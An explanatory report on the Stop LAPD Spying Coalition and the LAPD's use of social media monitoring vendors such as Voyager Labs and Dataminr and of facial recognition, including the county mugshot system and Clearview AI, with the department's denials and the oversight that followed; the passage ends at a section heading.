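# The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's campaigns against LAPD social media monitoring and facial recognition

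## The coalition, the police department and the two technologies

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is a community organization in Los Angeles that wants to end surveillance by the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD). It formed in 2011 and has since opposed many police programs, including the department's social media monitoring and facial recognition. Social media monitoring is the collection or analysis of online posts, profiles and connections, often with a vendor's software. The LAPD tested such software from Voyager Labs in 2019. Facial recognition software compares a face in an image with a database and returns the most similar faces. The coalition demanded a complete ban on police use of facial recognition, but in January 2021 the department's civilian overseers adopted a policy that permits it within limits.

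According to its *About Us* page, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition is based in Skid Row, a poor and heavily policed neighborhood of downtown Los Angeles, and works out of the Los Angeles Community Action Network (LA CAN). LA CAN is also its fiscal sponsor, meaning it accepts tax-exempt donations on the coalition's behalf. Volunteers do most of the coalition's work, and community donations fund most of it.

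Hamid Khan, one of the coalition's founders, came to the United States from Pakistan in 1979 and later founded the South Asian Network, an immigrant rights group, according to UCLA Luskin's short biography *Hamid Khan*. In the interview *Police Surveillance in Los Angeles* (Khan and Ugarte, 2023), Khan traced the coalition to the years after September 11, 2001, when the federal government built a nationwide system for sharing reports of suspicious activity. An officer could file a report on "observed behavior reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning" of a crime, a standard loose enough to cover photographing a building. The LAPD's own order on the subject, Special Order 11, let officers gather intelligence on behavior that was not criminal. *Fall WHAP! Series 'Black Out'*, an event notice from CalArts, an art school that hosted the group, gives that order as the reason the coalition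 formed.

In *We've Never Had Privacy*, Khan told the journalist Laura Flanders that the members came together in the summer of 2011. They spent six to eight months talking with homeless people, day laborers, undocumented immigrants and others before they went public. An early campaign tried to get the order rescinded. In January 2012 the LAPD replaced it with Special Order 1, which had basically the same content, according to the funder Resist in *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*. Khan is still the best-known organizer. Others who have spoken for the group include Matyos Kidane, who co-hosts the program Radio Insurrection with Khan, and Shakeer Rahman, whom a coalition update lists as a recurring guest.

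The street conversations convinced Khan that police gather information "with the intent to cause harm" and that privacy is only a small part of what is at stake. The coalition therefore asks who surveillance hurts, rather than whether a given search was lawful or proportionate, as a civil liberties lawyer might. It expects Black and brown residents to be hurt whatever the rules are. The Intercept's *L.A. Activists Want to Bring Surveillance Conversation Down to Earth* (2016) described the coalition's aim as tracking, publicizing and ultimately dismantling the LAPD's methods.

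The coalition's distrust of audits and rules comes in large part from an earlier fight against two predictive policing programs. LASER singled out "chronic offenders" and high-crime zones for police attention, and PredPol forecast the city blocks where crimes were likely. Courthouse News reported that the police department's overseers ordered an audit after advocates crowded a hearing in August 2018. The audit found informal training and weak central oversight. The LAPD shut LASER down in April 2019, but the coalition took the episode as proof that the department breaks whatever rules it has.

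Khan said in the 2023 interview that "reform is one of our biggest enemies," arguing that auditing and oversight let officials rebrand the same conduct. The coalition has acted on this view even when offered a role. When the LAPD proposed a community advisory board on police technology, the coalition and over two dozen other organizations, including the ACLU of Southern California, publicly rejected it, according to the coalition's index of letters and statements.

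### Records requests, public comment and weekly meetings

Much of the coalition's evidence comes from requests for government documents under the California Public Records Act. Khan described one project in which members requested the grant proposal the LAPD had used to seek federal money. They read it together, asking where the money came from, how many staff the program had, and who else was involved. They kept lawyers out of it at that stage.

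Anyone may request records from a public agency, which must release them or cite a legal exemption that allows it to withhold them. A requester who thinks the agency has wrongly refused, or who gets no answer, can sue, and a judge decides whether the agency must release the records. The coalition and the Los Angeles chapter of the National Lawyers Guild sued the city on December 22, 2015, over the LAPD's handling of records requests. A local blogger posted the court papers under the heading *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition*. The coalition later sued for records showing where surveillance cameras stood around Echo Park Lake, which the LAPD had refused to disclose.

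These lawsuits are somewhat at odds with the group's stated views. The London School of Economics profile *Stop LAPD Spying Coalition* describes it as uninterested in remedies from courts or legislatures, and quotes Khan as saying, "We've had enough lawsuits." The lawsuits are consistent with those views if the coalition sues to get documents and seeks change by other means. It then uses the documents in its factsheets, reports and open letters, and in its members' speeches at public meetings.

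The coalition also holds open meetings every Tuesday evening and posts recordings online, according to its home page, *Building community power TO ABOLISH the police state*. On August 18, 2026, members spoke at a meeting of the police department's civilian board about SWAT, license plate readers and new surveillance equipment, and that evening they taught people how to file a records request, according to the coalition's *Weekly Update 8/24* (2026). The following week they returned to the board, commented at a City Council committee that had intelligence-sharing centers on its agenda, and met with groups from across Southern California, according to *Weekly Update 08/31* (2026). *Gender & Sexuality* (2026), a notice for the September 1 meeting, listed "the attack on public records" on the program, and *War on Youth* (2026) announced another meeting for September 8.

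By then, license plate readers had become the coalition's most visible technology fight. *Data Driven Policing* (2026), the notice for August 25, promised news of a campaign to "Shut Down Flock", a company whose cameras read plates. Social media also remained on the coalition's agenda and was the subject of a monthly meeting in late October 2025, according to its *Weekly Update 11/03*.

### Who sets police policy

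Coalition members repeatedly address the Police Commission, formally the Board of Police Commissioners, a five-member civilian board that sets LAPD policy. The police chief runs the department and brings proposals to the commission for a vote. The commission's inspector general audits the department's conduct and recommends changes, which the commissioners need not adopt.

The LAPD drafted the facial recognition policy and sought approval for it. The commissioners approved it on January 12, 2021, and asked for a review of how officers used the technology. The Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General delivered that review almost two years later as the *Review of the Department's Use of Photo Comparison Technology* (2022).

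Events moved much faster in July 2026, in the dispute over Flock's 138 cameras in the city. The inspector general published a 98-page report on license plate readers on a Friday. On Saturday the LAPD's three-year contract with Flock expired, and the department announced that it had stopped working with the company, although it hoped to negotiate a new agreement. On Tuesday the commissioners approved the inspector general's recommendations, which included a halt to new cameras and contracts until the city had gathered more public input. The coalition had campaigned against Flock since at least March, and immigrant rights and civil liberties advocates had also criticized the company over reports that federal agencies could obtain its data.

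One recommendation in that package is relevant to software as well as cameras. The local outlet MyNewsLA reported in *LA Police Commission OKs Suspension of Flock Cameras Amid Contract Talks* (2026) that the inspector general wanted every contract with a plate reader vendor to require the commission's approval "regardless of cost". The phrase implies that cheaper agreements, which would include free trials, could go ahead without a vote. Both Voyager Labs and Clearview AI, a company that searches billions of photos copied from websites and social media, reached LAPD employees through such trials.

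The City Council has limited power over the police. It can veto many decisions of city commissions but cannot rewrite them, and a veto requires a two-thirds vote, or ten of its fifteen members. The Los Angeles Times described this arrangement as a compromise in *City Council's political trump card raises abuse of power accusations* (2014). A 1991 ballot measure had let the council take over commission decisions entirely, and a later rewrite of the city charter reduced that power. The office of Los Angeles Council District 13 argued in 2026 that the charter is unclear on whether elected officials can set department-wide police policy.

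That office backed a charter amendment to settle the question in the council's favor. The amendment won an early vote by 9 to 6, but on June 30 the council voted 8 to 6 to send it back to committee after a closed session about a lawsuit the police union had threatened, as MyNewsLA reported in *LA Council Punts Charter Reform on Non-Citizen Voting, Police Oversight* (2026). It therefore missed the November ballot, and the Police Commission remains the body to persuade. Voters approved all eight measures that reached them on November 3, according to *LA Council Prepares for New City Charter Proposals* (2026). One of these, the city's *City Ethics, Elections, and Governance. Charter Amendment EE* (2026), increases the authority of the inspector general, who audits the police.

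### How a facial recognition search works

Face unlock on a phone compares one face with one stored face. A police search is harder because it compares one face with millions and the right person may not be among them.

If a shop's security camera records a theft, an LAPD detective can take a still from the video, crop or enhance it if necessary, and search for a match in the county mugshot system, the department's authorized tool. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department has run this database since 2009 as part of its identification system, LACRIS. It holds about nine million booking photos of people whom deputies booked and fingerprinted at county jails, so the photos record arrests, not convictions. The detective must have passed a one-day training course, and the search must serve a criminal investigation. The LAPD calls this "photo comparison technology", but the inspector general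 treats the term as another name for facial recognition.

The detective submits the still, and an algorithm from the vendor DataWorks Plus analyzes the pattern of the face, including the eyes, nose, mouth, ears and chin. It does not use the color of the skin, hair or eyes, and it can miss moles, scars and tattoos. It compares the pattern with those of the stored photos and gives each photo a similarity score. The detective then receives a group of mugshots in order of similarity.

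A high rank on that list means that a mugshot resembles the still more than other mugshots do, which is not enough to identify anyone. If the thief was never booked into a county jail, every face on the list belongs to someone else. The coalition argues in its *Factsheet* on facial recognition that a search for the most similar face directs suspicion at people who already have a history with the police, and can do so on resemblance alone. The inspector general lists masks, hats, sunglasses, aging, facial hair, poor lighting and lens distortion among the things that can interfere with a comparison.

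The detective then looks through the candidates and decides whether any is worth pursuing. Under both county and LAPD rules, a match cannot be the sole basis for a detention or an arrest, so the detective needs other evidence, such as proof that the candidate was near the shop or had the stolen goods. Detectives also use the system, less often, to build photographic lineups for witnesses. In the second quarter of 2021, the LAPD counted 331 cases in which detectives searched for an investigative lead and 16 in which they wanted a lineup. When a lineup is based on a search result, a witness's choice should be treated with some caution as confirmation of the match, because the software picked the candidate for looking like the thief and the witness may pick the same person for the same reason.

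A false match links the image to the wrong person, and it causes harm when the follow-up is not thorough enough to catch it. The inspector general called the risk of a wrongful arrest "always of paramount concern". California legislators had already written in a 2019 law that the technology has repeatedly misidentified women, young people and people of color. The follow-up rule is the main safeguard against such errors, and how well it works depends on what detectives do after the list appears.

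### Keyword alerts, connection analysis and fake accounts

Facial recognition starts with an unknown face. Social media monitoring can start with almost anything, and the term covers at least three practices.

Keyword alerts start with a topic, so police don't need a suspect to use them. An officer gives the software a list of words, hashtags or places, and it flags public posts that contain them, including posts by people who are merely discussing a protest or reporting on one. The most common weakness of these alerts is that they miss context. A song lyric, a joke and a real threat can use the same words, so someone has to read the posts to tell them apart.

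Connection analysis software gathers a person's friends, followers, groups, likes and comments and draws them as a network, sometimes ranking who seems closest or most influential. The network shows that people have been in contact but shows little about what the contact meant. Investigators may learn quickly whom a suspect knows, but they also acquire information on many people whose only link to the case is that they know the suspect or once argued with the suspect in a comment thread.

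Officers don't need special software to use fake accounts. An officer invents a person with a name and photograph, then sends a friend request or asks to join a group in order to read material hidden from the public. This is closer to undercover work than to data analysis, and it usually reaches fewer people at a time.

Officers can use the three methods together. They can find a post through an alert, identify the author's friends through connection analysis, and join the friends' private group with a fake account. Rules that cover only one method leave much of this monitoring unregulated. A vote on software purchases would not cover an officer using an invented profile, and limits on undercover accounts would not affect a program that collects thousands of public posts.

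## Voyager Labs and LAPD's monitoring of social media

Most of the public evidence about the LAPD's social media monitoring comes from a lawsuit brought by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, rather than by the coalition. The center asked the department for records on January 30, 2020, and by mid-March it had received three documents, two of them already public. The LAPD then closed the request. Other requesters had obtained material that was missing from this response, so the center concluded that the search was inadequate and sued on November 17, 2020. It eventually received more than 10,000 pages, which its *LAPD Social Media Monitoring Documents* (2021) describes batch by batch.

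A local blog posted the LAPD's 2015 social media guide in April 2019, under the heading *Presenting Copies Of LAPD Social Media Policies And Guidelines* (2019). Information about vendors was harder to find. The LAPD told another requester that it had no contracts for social media monitoring services, according to *Police social media monitoring contracts/manuals (Los Angeles Police Department)* on MuckRock, a site that publishes records requests. Such an answer can be accurate but misleading, because the department often tried products without buying them or paid for them with outside money.

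The coalition played a smaller role. Khan criticized the practices in the press, and in May 2022 the group invited a Brennan Center speaker to explain the records at a public meeting. It filed its own records request after learning that a vendor had alerted the police to that meeting.

### The Voyager trial

Voyager Labs, a private company registered in the United Kingdom, collects and analyzes social media data. The LAPD tested its VoyagerAnalytics software from July to November 2019. Voyager claimed that the software could collect data without leaving a trace and could reconstruct closed profiles and closed Facebook groups from public information. The claim about reconstruction is partly plausible, since a user who hides their friends list still appears on the public lists of their friends. Voyager also claimed to identify the people "most invested in a given stance: emotionally, ideologically,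 and personally", which is much harder to infer from posts.

The LAPD was particularly interested in another tool, VoyagerGenesis, which analyzes the data a platform hands over in response to a warrant. Police need a judge's approval to get this data, but not to collect public posts.

Most of the criticism has focused on two case studies that Voyager sent the department. Both concern events in 2020, after the trial had ended, so they are evidence of what Voyager was selling, not of how LAPD officers used the software.

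The first was about Adam Alsahli, who in May 2020 attacked a naval base in Corpus Christi, Texas. Voyager later examined his accounts to show how its software could assess risk. Without human review, the software rated a person's "ties to or affinity for Islamic fundamentalism or extremism" on a color scale from green through orange to red. It drew on material including pictures with Islamic themes and signs of pride in Arab heritage. It rated Alsahli's posts orange.

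The Brennan Center's *LAPD Documents Show What One Social Media Surveillance Firm Promises Police* (2021) pointed out that millions of people who are Muslim or speak Arabic post similar things. The problem is worse because attacks are rare. If ten people in a city of a million were planning violence, and software caught all ten while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else, police would have a list of about 10,010 people, of whom 10,000 were planning nothing. That assumption is generous, and the Brennan Center found that Voyager had offered no proof that its software could judge ideology with any accuracy.

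The second case study began with Bahgat Saber, a Muslim Brotherhood activist in New York who had urged followers to infect Egyptian consular staff with Covid-19. Voyager extracted information from the profiles of nearly 4,000 of Saber's Facebook friends. It concluded that it could not tag any of them as an extremist threat, then examined their friends and reported an "affinity" for violent ideologies in part of this wider network. It still classed two New Yorkers among Saber's connections as threats, because they worked for US government agencies, were associated with Saber and had links to "known extremist accounts".

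The Brennan Center called this "a roadmap for guilt by association." People's online contacts include distant relatives, old classmates and people they met once at an event. Even holding extreme beliefs is not a crime.

In emails, LAPD staff raised different doubts. One asked Voyager not to activate a feature that would track changes in a profile's content and connections, because it was too close to "active monitoring". Another worried about Voyager's monitoring capabilities after the public outcry over Geofeedia, an earlier vendor. The emails suggest that the department was anxious about how monitoring would look. The Brennan Center mentions no similar anxiety about the risk scores.

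The LAPD and Voyager Labs were still discussing a purchase in 2020 when the department dropped the plan, citing projected budget shortfalls during the pandemic. In June 2021 the LAPD told the Brennan Center that it was not using VoyagerAnalytics, but a department planning document from that September stated that it was using Voyager. The department's counsel believed the statement was an error, which is plausible given the abandoned purchase. An audit might have confirmed this, but the LAPD had acknowledged in April 2021 that it had never audited its social media monitoring. The department has confirmed using Voyager only in the 2019 trial.

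In January 2023, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Voyager in a separate case over how it obtained its data. The complaint accused Voyager of scraping, or automatically copying, data from Meta's platforms and licensing it for profit (Meta, 2023). In Meta's announcement of the suit, *Leading the Fight Against Scraping-for-Hire*, Romero (2023) alleged that Voyager had used fake accounts to copy posts, photos and friends lists that logged-in users could see. Meta said there were 38,000 fake accounts and more than 600,000 people affected, according to MediaPost's *Analytics Company Voyager Labs Settles Scraping Battle With Meta*.

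Voyager replied that the contract claim was vague, that Meta had confused it with its subsidiaries, and that California courts lacked jurisdiction over the hacking claims. The judge rejected those arguments in May 2024, and the companies settled that December, before any court had decided whether Meta's allegations were true. Voyager accepted a permanent injunction, paid Meta an undisclosed amount, and agreed to stop scraping Facebook and Instagram and to delete the data it had taken from them. The reported terms cover only Meta's platforms, although Romero had also accused Voyager of scraping Twitter, YouTube, LinkedIn and Telegram. The settlement did not restrict the police, who were not a party to it.

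### Interview cards, fake accounts and protest keywords

Software like Voyager's is more useful when police know which accounts belong to whom, and LAPD officers had been collecting that information on the street for years. In May 2015 Chief Charlie Beck told them to record social media and email accounts on field interview cards. Officers can fill out these cards on anyone they stop, question or otherwise come into contact with, including people they do not suspect of a crime. In July 2020 Beck's successor, Michel Moore, reminded officers to complete the cards fully and warned that supervisors would check.

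The Brennan Center looked at 40 other cities and found no department that used its cards this way, though details were sparse, according to HeySoCal's *LAPD responds to report on its practice of collecting social media*. The LAPD loads its cards into software from Palantir, a data analysis company, where officers can also search arrest records, personal relationships and license plate data.

The LAPD (2021) defended the practice on September 9, 2021, saying that the cards help officers remember interviews and "stay in contact with people who can help us solve crimes," and that people now use social media as often as calls, texts or emails. This is a reasonable case for asking a willing witness, but a weaker one for asking everyone an officer interviews, since a social media account, unlike a phone number, can lead to a person's friends and opinions. Beck gave a different reason in his memo,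 comparing an online persona to a nickname or alias and saying that it could be "highly beneficial to investigations," according to the Free Speech Project's *Documents reveal LAPD tracks individuals’ social media handles, email accounts* (2021).

Khan compared the cards to stop and frisk, the practice of stopping and searching people on the street. The cards could also contain false information. In 2020, prosecutors charged six officers with falsifying information on cards and accused them of mislabeling people as gang members. The department told The Guardian in September 2021 that it was updating its card policy. The LAPD's list of special orders includes a revision on field interviews dated March 22, 2023, but its title does not show whether officers must still ask for social media handles.

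Officers could also use a false name to look at accounts. The 2015 guide let them create a "Fictitious Online Persona" without documentation or a supervisor's approval, according to Tech Policy Press' *Meta Fires a Warning Shot Against Police Surveillance*, and a training video told them to set up a "dummy account" for Facebook searches. The anti-terrorism section had a stricter rule only for continuing conversations with an identified person or group. Its officers could still use an invented identity to develop profiles or assess threats without departmental approval.

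Facebook objected after the Brennan Center published the records. In a letter to Moore on November 11, 2021, Meta (2021) told the LAPD to stop using fake accounts, impersonating people and collecting data for surveillance. The company promised to disable any fake accounts it identified and to act against vendors that broke its terms. It conceded that it might be up to the LAPD to decide whether the policies were legitimate.

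The LAPD also searched social media by topic, using Geofeedia from 2014 to 2016 with money from a privately funded police foundation. The department's search terms included #BlackLivesMatter, #SayHerName and the names of Sandra Bland, who died in a Texas jail, and Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old whom police shot in Cleveland. Geofeedia lost access to Twitter and Facebook data after the ACLU of Northern California revealed that such companies were marketing their products as a way to monitor protesters, and the LAPD stopped using it in 2017.

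Three years later, in October and November 2020, the department tried ABTShield, a tool from the Polish company EDGE NPD that supposedly detects disinformation campaigns. EDGE NPD told the LAPD that bots and trolls were attacking the department with "police brutality misinformation and 'defund the police' narratives". During the trial, the company sent the LAPD about 70,000 tweets a day, almost two million in total, on topics the department had chosen, including civil unrest, election security and American policing. At five seconds a tweet, one person would need about 97 hours to read a single day's tweets.

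The Brennan Center's *Third-Party Vendors of Social Media Monitoring Tools for Law Enforcement Agencies* found that the trial had little to do with disinformation and that EDGE NPD gave the LAPD no support for its claim that it could detect bots and trolls. At the department's request, the company also followed particular accounts, including those of two anti-fascist groups and one that posted updates on protests.

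A March 2021 city report on the LAPD's response to the previous year's protests recommended buying software to analyze social media. That year the department used a federal anti-terrorism grant to buy licenses for Media Sonar, which builds profiles of people's online presence and connections. The department told the Brennan Center that it had not signed a contract with the company.

### An alert about the coalition's own meeting

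In May 2022 the coalition held its first in-person Tuesday meeting since the pandemic began, at a community space called the Robinson S.P.A.C.E. The meeting was about the LAPD's social media monitoring, and the speakers included someone from the Brennan Center and a Guardian journalist who had written about the records.

NC4, a company that apparently monitors social media, had sent the LAPD a "Planned Protest" alert about the event. The alert described a demonstration against "alleged LAPD social media surveillance" and mentioned possible disruptions. According to the Brennan Center (2022), Robin Petering, a cofounder of the space, discovered the alert that August by requesting LAPD emails that mentioned its address. The emails also included internal police updates that listed union actions, a Tupac Shakur exhibit and a Black Lives Matter event honoring mothers.

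The Brennan Center did not report that police came to the meeting or acted on the alert. The episode is still good evidence that alert services can turn a lawful discussion into a possible police matter. An officer who read only the alert would have had no reason to doubt it. The episode also raised a question about the lawsuit, because NC4's name appeared nowhere in the thousands of pages the LAPD had produced. The coalition filed its own records request about the company.

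### Dataminr and the argument over public posts

Dataminr is the social media monitoring vendor with the longest known relationship with the LAPD. The company has privileged access to every public post on Twitter (now X), and it scans posts to send clients short alerts about events. The LAPD had a trial of the service in 2016, scheduled to coincide with a May Day protest, and another in August 2019. In 2020 the department acknowledged a trial but denied having a contract with Dataminr or using it in connection with the protests after police killed George Floyd, according to The Intercept's *Police Surveilled George Floyd Protests With Help From Twitter-Affiliated Startup Dataminr*.

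Emails from that summer undercut the second denial, though they do not contradict the statement about a contract. L.A. TACO's *Official Emails Show That LAPD Worked With A Controversial Social Media Surveillance* reported in September 2021 that LAPD officers had received dozens of posts about the protests through Dataminr. One was a tweet about gunshots downtown, which reached an officer within minutes. Another was by the L.A. TACO reporter, posted while covering a protest, to which Dataminr added an approximate address one block from the reporter's real position.

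Dataminr was still sending the LAPD alerts three years later. The Intercept obtained LAPD emails from October 2023 to April 2024 in which Dataminr flagged more than 50 protests, at least a dozen of them in advance. Many concerned the war in Gaza. The department had feeds with names such as "LA demonstrations", which suggests that it wanted this information. On October 12, 2023, a Dataminr account manager wrote to three officers about a rally planned for two days later outside the Israeli consulate and linked to a professor's tweet. It is unclear whether the LAPD used any of these alerts to plan its response to protests, or on what terms it received them.

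Dataminr maintains that this is not surveillance because its alerts are news and contain only what any user could find by browsing public posts. Critics answer that no user could find all of it. The company's own marketing supports the critics' point. Dataminr told police that 30,000 people working around the clock could process only 1 percent of the data it takes in.

The critics' case is more convincing. A plainclothes officer who follows someone through public streets sees nothing private, but most people would call that surveillance. "Monitoring activities and forwarding information to police is clearly surveillance," the law professor Andrew Ferguson told The Intercept. Dataminr's stronger argument is that it follows events and, unlike Voyager, does not build networks of people's contacts. But that argument has limits, because Dataminr's alerts included usernames, profile descriptions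 and follower counts, and police could search the alerts after receiving them.

Adam Scott Wandt, a public policy professor who has trained police in social media monitoring, argued in *LAPD Case Sheds Light On Agencies' Social Media Monitoring* (Poggio, 2022) that police may observe public speech without a warrant and that detecting threats matters more than the comfort of "a few individuals". The tweet about gunshots is the sort of post he had in mind, but Dataminr also sent the LAPD angry posts by Taylor Swift fans about Ticketmaster under the heading "L.A. Threats and Disruptions". Khan told L.A. TACO that some organizers now have many of their most important conversations face to face. The account is anecdotal, but it describes the kind of effect that civil liberties lawyers predict.

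Whether the monitoring is racially biased is also disputed. Sources at Dataminr told The Intercept (2020) that staff brought prejudices to their work and were pressured to search particular neighborhoods and housing complexes for crime. The company denied that its alerts were related to users' race or ethnicity. Wandt, who defends monitoring, conceded that it has affected racial groups differently and said agencies must work to remove bias.

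Khan said in the same L.A. TACO interview that the coalition had been pressing the LAPD "to stop these activities and for them to dismantle these programs". Khan cited how quickly a network grows. Someone with ten friends, each of whom has ten more, can lead police to about a hundred people. The Brennan Center instead asked for public oversight and strict limits on police use of social media.

In August 2022, the Police Commission voted unanimously to require a detailed proposal before the LAPD deploys a new type of technology. The proposal must cover what data the department will collect, how long it will keep the data and how it will prevent misuse. The commissioners then discuss the proposal in public and vote on it, according to *Police Commission Sets New Rules for LAPD's Use of Surveillance Tech*. It is uncertain how far the rule covers alerts that a vendor sends by email, and Dataminr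 was sending them more than a year after the vote. The emails that The Intercept obtained end in April 2024, so they don't show which services the LAPD uses today. The department may want more of these services soon, as an officer told Cobwebs, another monitoring vendor, in February 2020 that the LAPD might license its software to prepare for the 2028 Olympics.

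## LAPD's undisclosed use of facial recognition and Clearview AI

The LAPD's first known trials of facial recognition took place in late 2004, when officers in the Rampart area, just west of downtown, tested it on people they had stopped in the street. The department discussed the results openly with reporters. It began denying that it used the technology years later, after searches had become routine.

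### The Rampart and San Fernando Valley trials

Neven Vision, a software company in Santa Monica, donated two hand-held computers with cameras to the Rampart officers because it wanted a field test. The software compared a person's face with photos of recent fugitives and dozens of local gang members. Captain Charles Beck, who later became chief, called it "a mobile electronic mug book."

SecurityInfoWatch described one stop in which two officers questioned two men who had been riding illegally on one bicycle. The officers suspected the men of belonging to a gang, which might have meant they were violating a gang injunction, a court order that bars named people from activities such as gathering in public. An officer pointed the device at one of the men, and within seconds it displayed nine similar faces and rated one of them a 94 percent match. The man was the gang member it had matched,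 and the officers arrested him after searching him and finding a small amount of methamphetamine.

Officers used the devices about 25 times in two months and made 19 arrests, 16 for alleged violations of a gang injunction and three on felony warrants. They also cleared one man they had mistaken for someone else. A judge dismissed one case after questioning the technology, though prosecutors refiled it. The arrests are weak evidence that the software worked well, because officers chose whom to scan and might have identified some of the same people without it.

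In a news release, the LAPD (2005) said that officers did not make arrests solely because of the software and remained responsible for confirming a person's identity. The bicycle stop shows a limit of that safeguard, because the match led to the search that produced the drugs. In the same release, the department announced cameras in MacArthur Park with facial recognition software that could scan for fugitives.

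In January 2013 the LAPD unveiled 16 mobile cameras in the west San Fernando Valley, which cost $680,000. A councilman's office claimed they could recognize faces at up to 600 feet, according to *LAPD unveils surveillance cameras in west San Fernando Valley* (Flores, 2013). The department's own launch notice, *Crime Fighting Surveillance Camera System Goes Live in the West San Fernando* (2013), did not mention facial recognition.

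Later accounts of these cameras became more certain without much new evidence. A 2014 LA Weekly article, which survives on ZNetwork as *Forget the NSA, LAPD Spies on Millions*, reported that the software "purportedly" looked for people on "hot lists" because they had open warrants or police had recorded them as gang members. The newspaper could not get a comment from the LAPD on how well the system worked. Researchers at Georgetown University's law school cited that article in *A. Deployment*, part of The Perpetual Line-Up, and wrote that "it appears" the system searched the face of everyone who walked by. In December 2020, the coalition told the Police Commission that Georgetown's analysis "showed" this.

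The LAPD said in 2020 that it did not scan crowds or use facial recognition on live video. Its own publicity from 2005 suggests that this was not always true. However, there is no record of a match from the Valley cameras, and it is unclear whether officers ever used facial recognition there.

### The denials and the 30,000 searches

From 2009, the LAPD had free access to the county mugshot system, which returned up to 250 candidates for each image. Officers had to follow the county's rules, but the LAPD had no formal policy of its own until 2021.

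When Georgetown researchers requested documents on facial recognition for The Perpetual Line-Up (2016), the LAPD answered that it had "no records responsive" to the request, although it had publicized such systems in 2005 and 2013. In 2019, LAPD spokesman Josh Rubenstein told the Los Angeles Times, "We actually do not use facial recognition in the Department," apart from "a few limited instances" in which outside agencies had used it during joint investigations.

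The best-documented refusal involved a local blogger, who asked for the department's facial recognition policies in September 2019. The LAPD extended its deadline six times and then, in June 2020, said it had no such records. The blogger later obtained emails written by the analyst handling the request, which showed that the analyst had received a message listing the department's rules on facial recognition and that a colleague had confirmed in May that a formal notice to detectives was finished.

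The blogger published a complaint about this, *We Now Know That The LAPD Lied To A Whole Series Of* (2020). The emails are strong evidence that the answer was false and that someone working on the request had reason to know it. They don't prove that the detective who signed the final refusal lied, and the complaint itself raised the possibility that the detective had never asked the analyst what the search had turned up.

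The coalition said the LAPD had refused its requests too. A footnote in its December 14, 2020, letter cited two request numbers, but one was the blogger's, and the coalition did not say who had filed the other.

On September 21, 2020, the Los Angeles Times reported that LAPD officers had used the county's facial recognition system 29,817 times between November 6, 2009, and September 11, 2020. Security Today's *LAPD has used facial-recognition software 30K times in last decade, records show* reproduced part of the story. About 330 employees had access. The total averages seven or eight searches a day, but recent use was much heavier. Officers had made 3,750 of the searches since February 2020, according to Business Insider's *LAPD officers reportedly used facial recognition 30,000 times in the past decade* (2020), which is at least 16 a day.

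These figures count searches, and detectives can run several in one investigation, so the number of people they were looking for was probably much smaller. The LAPD could not say how many arrests had followed.

Rubenstein confirmed that a task force investigating arsons, burglaries and other crimes during that summer's protests over police shootings had used the system. According to the AP, he said the LAPD never arrested anyone "based solely on facial recognition results." The Times story is evidence that police searched for crime suspects in images from the protests, but not that they tried to identify everyone who marched.

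Assistant Chief Horace Frank said the department's use of the technology was "no secret" and that he had told the Police Commission about it two years earlier. He described the recent denials, including the one to the Times, as "just mistakes." Rubenstein, however, told Business Insider that his 2019 statement had been about a bill on body cameras and had meant only that the LAPD did not use facial recognition with those cameras or to scan crowds. The Times replied that neither its question nor his answer had mentioned body cameras. Frank's and Rubenstein's explanations are hard to reconcile, since an accurate statement about body cameras would not have been a mistake.

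The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Facial Recognition Letter to the LAPC* (2020) accused the LAPD of "lying to the public" and argued that the commissioners should not reward years of concealment by approving a policy. It also asked them to investigate how the earlier facial recognition searches had affected residents. Three other groups signed the letter, including Black Lives Matter – Los Angeles.

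The coalition is right that isolated errors are a poor explanation. The LAPD gave similar false answers to academics, a newspaper and a blogger over at least four years, and corrected itself only after the Times challenged it. But "secretly" is too strong, because the LAPD had announced the technology in a news release and, by Frank's account, discussed it with its overseers. The false answers are well documented, but there is little evidence of the intent behind them. The coalition's factsheet on facial recognition also wrongly dates the Times report to 2019 and the LAPD's first use of the county system to 2012.

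### How Clearview AI reached detectives

The LAPD had authorized the county system described in the Times report, but some employees were also using Clearview AI without authorization. Unlike the county system, Clearview can return matches for almost anyone whose photo is online.

Clearview often gave police free trials without an agreement with their department. It once encouraged officers to "run wild" and test the software on friends and family, according to BuzzFeed News' *Los Angeles Police Just Banned The Use Of Commercial Facial Recognition*. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General later reported that LAPD employees had apparently received their trials through a training course on criminal investigation. Seven of them did not know they had accounts.

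The first public sign that the LAPD had used Clearview was an email, obtained through a records request, in which a detective in the Commercial Crimes Division discussed his use of the product with a company representative. When the Times sent the email to the LAPD in September 2020, Rubenstein replied that Clearview had asked the detective to evaluate the product, and that he had tried it once with an image unrelated to any crime and got no results. Rubenstein also said that LAPD personnel had not used Clearview in a criminal investigation.

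Frank contradicted that last claim about two months later. In November, after BuzzFeed News told the department that it had documents listing more than two dozen LAPD employees as Clearview users, he acknowledged that two investigators had used the service on cases, each time with an image from a security camera. He knew of an arrest in one case but did not know what part the software had played in it. Governing's *Los Angeles Police Ban Use of Third-Party Facial Recognition*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times story, contains both his account and Rubenstein's earlier one.

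The LAPD had also denied using any such service when it answered a records request. In June 2020, the journalist Todd Feathers asked for manuals and usage logs for facial recognition systems, naming Clearview as an example. In an undated reply, the department told him that its employees used only the county system (Feathers, 2020, *Facial recognition audit logs/usage statistics (Los Angeles Police Department)*). According to the documents BuzzFeed News obtained, the Clearview searches took place months before his request. The LAPD staff who answered him may not have known about the searches, since the accounts belonged to individual employees.

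### The notice of November 13, 2020

On November 13, Deputy Chief John McMahon sent a notice to the whole department barring employees from using "third-party commercial facial recognition services" and from running facial recognition searches for outside agencies. Anyone using the technology had to complete training first. Officers could still use the county mugshot system, which was now explicitly the only one allowed.

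McMahon objected to where Clearview got its photos. He wrote that commercial systems relied on "non-criminal source images," and he told BuzzFeed News that taking pictures "from all over the place" raised concerns about public trust. His objection applied only to that kind of database, so it gave the department no reason to stop using facial recognition to search mugshots.

The LAPD also blocked Clearview's website on its computers, though this would not stop employees from using personal phones. It punished no one, and Frank said the employees had broken no rule because the department had no policy against commercial facial recognition until that week.

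Frank told BuzzFeed News that the LAPD issued the notice after reporters "brought to our attention that we had employees who used Clearview." Those reporters therefore deserve most of the credit for the prohibition. The coalition said it had already sought facial recognition records without success, but nothing suggests that it helped uncover the Clearview accounts. Its letter to the commissioners came a month later and did not mention Clearview.

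### Two counts that do not match

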